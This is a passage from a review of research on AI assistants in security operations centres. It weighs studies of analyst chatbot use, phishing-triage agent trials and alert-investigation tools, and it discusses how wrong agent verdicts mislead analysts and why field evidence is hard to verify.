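The measured times include interruptions, so the work itself probably took less time than the table shows. But analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, and they may have picked those it could handle quickly. The figures for A2 and A3 are consistent with a real time saving, while those for A5 are consistent with one only if most of A5's tickets were complex.

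### What analysts ask a chatbot

The Companion investigates before the analyst asks it anything specific. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler arrangement, in which analysts at the security company eSentire could ask GPT-4 questions in a browser. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts sent 3,090 usable queries. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the study.

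About 31% of the queries concerned commands, which analysts typically pasted in with a question such as "what does this do?". Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about code. Across all topics, analysts wanted to know what something did, what it meant or how to explain it in about half of the queries. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

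Singh and colleagues and CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) both conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves. They may be right, but the set-up could also explain why analysts didn't ask for verdicts more often. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command, but it couldn't look at the payroll clerk's other sign-ins, so an analyst had little reason to ask it for a verdict on a suspicious sign-in to the clerk's account. Analysts might ask for verdicts more often if the model could investigate.

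The number of people using the chatbot each month rose from 4 to a peak of 25. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 13 analysts stopped using it within two months, three of them after an apparent failure such as a wrong answer or a refusal. The study didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or whether they made investigations faster.

Using a model to help with writing can also introduce errors. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Those that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were easier to read.

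### A randomised trial with phishing emails

A controlled experiment can measure accuracy because the researchers know the correct answers. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that judges emails that staff have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company, and each judged 25 real emails. One group worked alone, one saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and one got the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that the agent had ordered them.

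The headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and that their F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume that the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts see only the rest. The participants actually judged all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the gains afterwards by combining their answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others. For the full queue, the group with the agent took 50.5 minutes and the group without it 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds per email, but they add up only as minutes for the whole queue.)

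The headline figures also depend on the agent being perfect, as it was on the study's 93 emails, only 11 of which were malicious. Microsoft's larger internal tests put the agent's precision and recall at about 80%. At that level, the gain in malicious emails found per minute is still large, but falls from 6.5 times to 5 times.

Bono gave some emails the wrong verdict to see how analysts would respond. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

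| Email | Agent's verdict | Errors by analysts who saw the verdict | Errors by analysts working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |

A correct "harmless" verdict prevented many false alarms, but a wrong one nearly tripled the share of malicious emails that analysts missed. The Companion's 38 benign drafts pose the same danger, although the analysts using it had more evidence to examine and were not rushing through a queue for pay.

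Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent considers harmless, since they tend to agree with it. But analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had labelled harmless, all of which would be missed if the agent closed them automatically. Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are malicious, roughly the proportion in Bono's sample. With precision and recall of 80%, the agent would close 882 emails, about 24 of them malicious. At the speed measured in the trial, analysts would need about 26 hours to review the 882, and they would catch about 13 of the 24. A SOC might reasonably decide that this is too much work, but it would be choosing to miss those 13 emails.

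The wrong verdicts were also artificial, because the agent had recognised the malicious emails in the study. Emails that really fool it may be harder for people to recognise too. The results don't necessarily extend to other types of alert, although Microsoft has extended the same agent, in preview, to some identity and cloud alerts, according to its *Security Alert Triage Agent* page.

### Two other comparisons

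The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry non-profit, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts with or without an agent from Dropzone AI. Dropzone supported the project and is a member of the alliance, which says the company had no influence on the content. The group without the agent used Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

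The first alert was about access to cloud storage and the second about failed logins. Participants with the agent finished 45% faster on the first and 61% faster on the second. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97% of them reached the right conclusion on the first alert, compared with 68% of those without the agent. On the second, the figures were 85% and 63%. Participants had to decide whether each alert needed further action, and both alerts seem to have needed it, so an assistant that always recommended action would also have raised the scores.

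The alliance also reports that the agent reduced fatigue. Its evidence is that investigations became 29% less complete from the first alert to the second without the agent, and 16% less complete with it. But two alerts are unlikely to tire an analyst, and the second may have been harder to investigate fully.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that directs analysts to the most relevant details of a network alert. A single round of help raised accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% and cut the average time per alert from 187 to 142 seconds. These percentages correspond to 13 people judging four alerts in each condition. Most of the gain in accuracy came from false alarms, which nobody recognised without help and about half recognised with it. A version that repeatedly offered help left accuracy at 65.4% and saved almost no time.

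### When nobody knows what a closed alert was

Field studies find problems that none of these experiments could have shown, because the people, the logs and the consequences are real. Two examples are that the Companion lacked local knowledge about student tunnels and that analysts ignored correct results that came without screenshots. The main weakness of field studies is that nobody knows the right answer for most tickets.

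Suppose an analyst mistakes an attacker's sign-in to the payroll clerk's account for business travel and closes the alert. If the attacker does nothing else to attract attention, the SOC's records will continue to list the alert as benign. An agent that recommended closing it would then appear to agree with the expert, and one that recommended escalating it would appear to have raised a false alarm. AWS's estimate that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of attacks may have the same flaw, because undiscovered attacks can't be counted.

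Banstola and colleagues suggest having independent analysts redo some tickets. This would reveal careless decisions, particularly if the second analyst couldn't see the Companion's draft, but finding missed attacks would require a large sample. If one in a thousand dismissed tickets involved a real attack, a review of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of including one. The SOC would have to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance. It could learn more from fewer tickets by staging harmless attacks on its own network and checking whether analysts dismissed the resulting alerts.

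Field studies also tend to lack a comparison group. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), an earlier paper by Bono and two colleagues, associates adopting Microsoft's Security Copilot with a 30% reduction in the time to resolve incidents. The study used records from live operations and compared changes over time, but Bono and colleagues acknowledge that other differences could explain the result. An organisation that buys a new assistant may also be hiring staff or improving its detection rules. Banstola and colleagues considered a controlled experiment too disruptive for the SOC. Withholding the draft for a random selection of the tickets that analysts bring to the Companion might be less disruptive.

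Outsiders can't check much of this evidence either. Banstola and colleagues published their coding rules and totals, but a confidentiality agreement prevents them from releasing the tickets, the transcripts or the Companion's code. An attacker could learn from the code alone which logs the SOC consults and when its analysts stop investigating, and use that to avoid detection.
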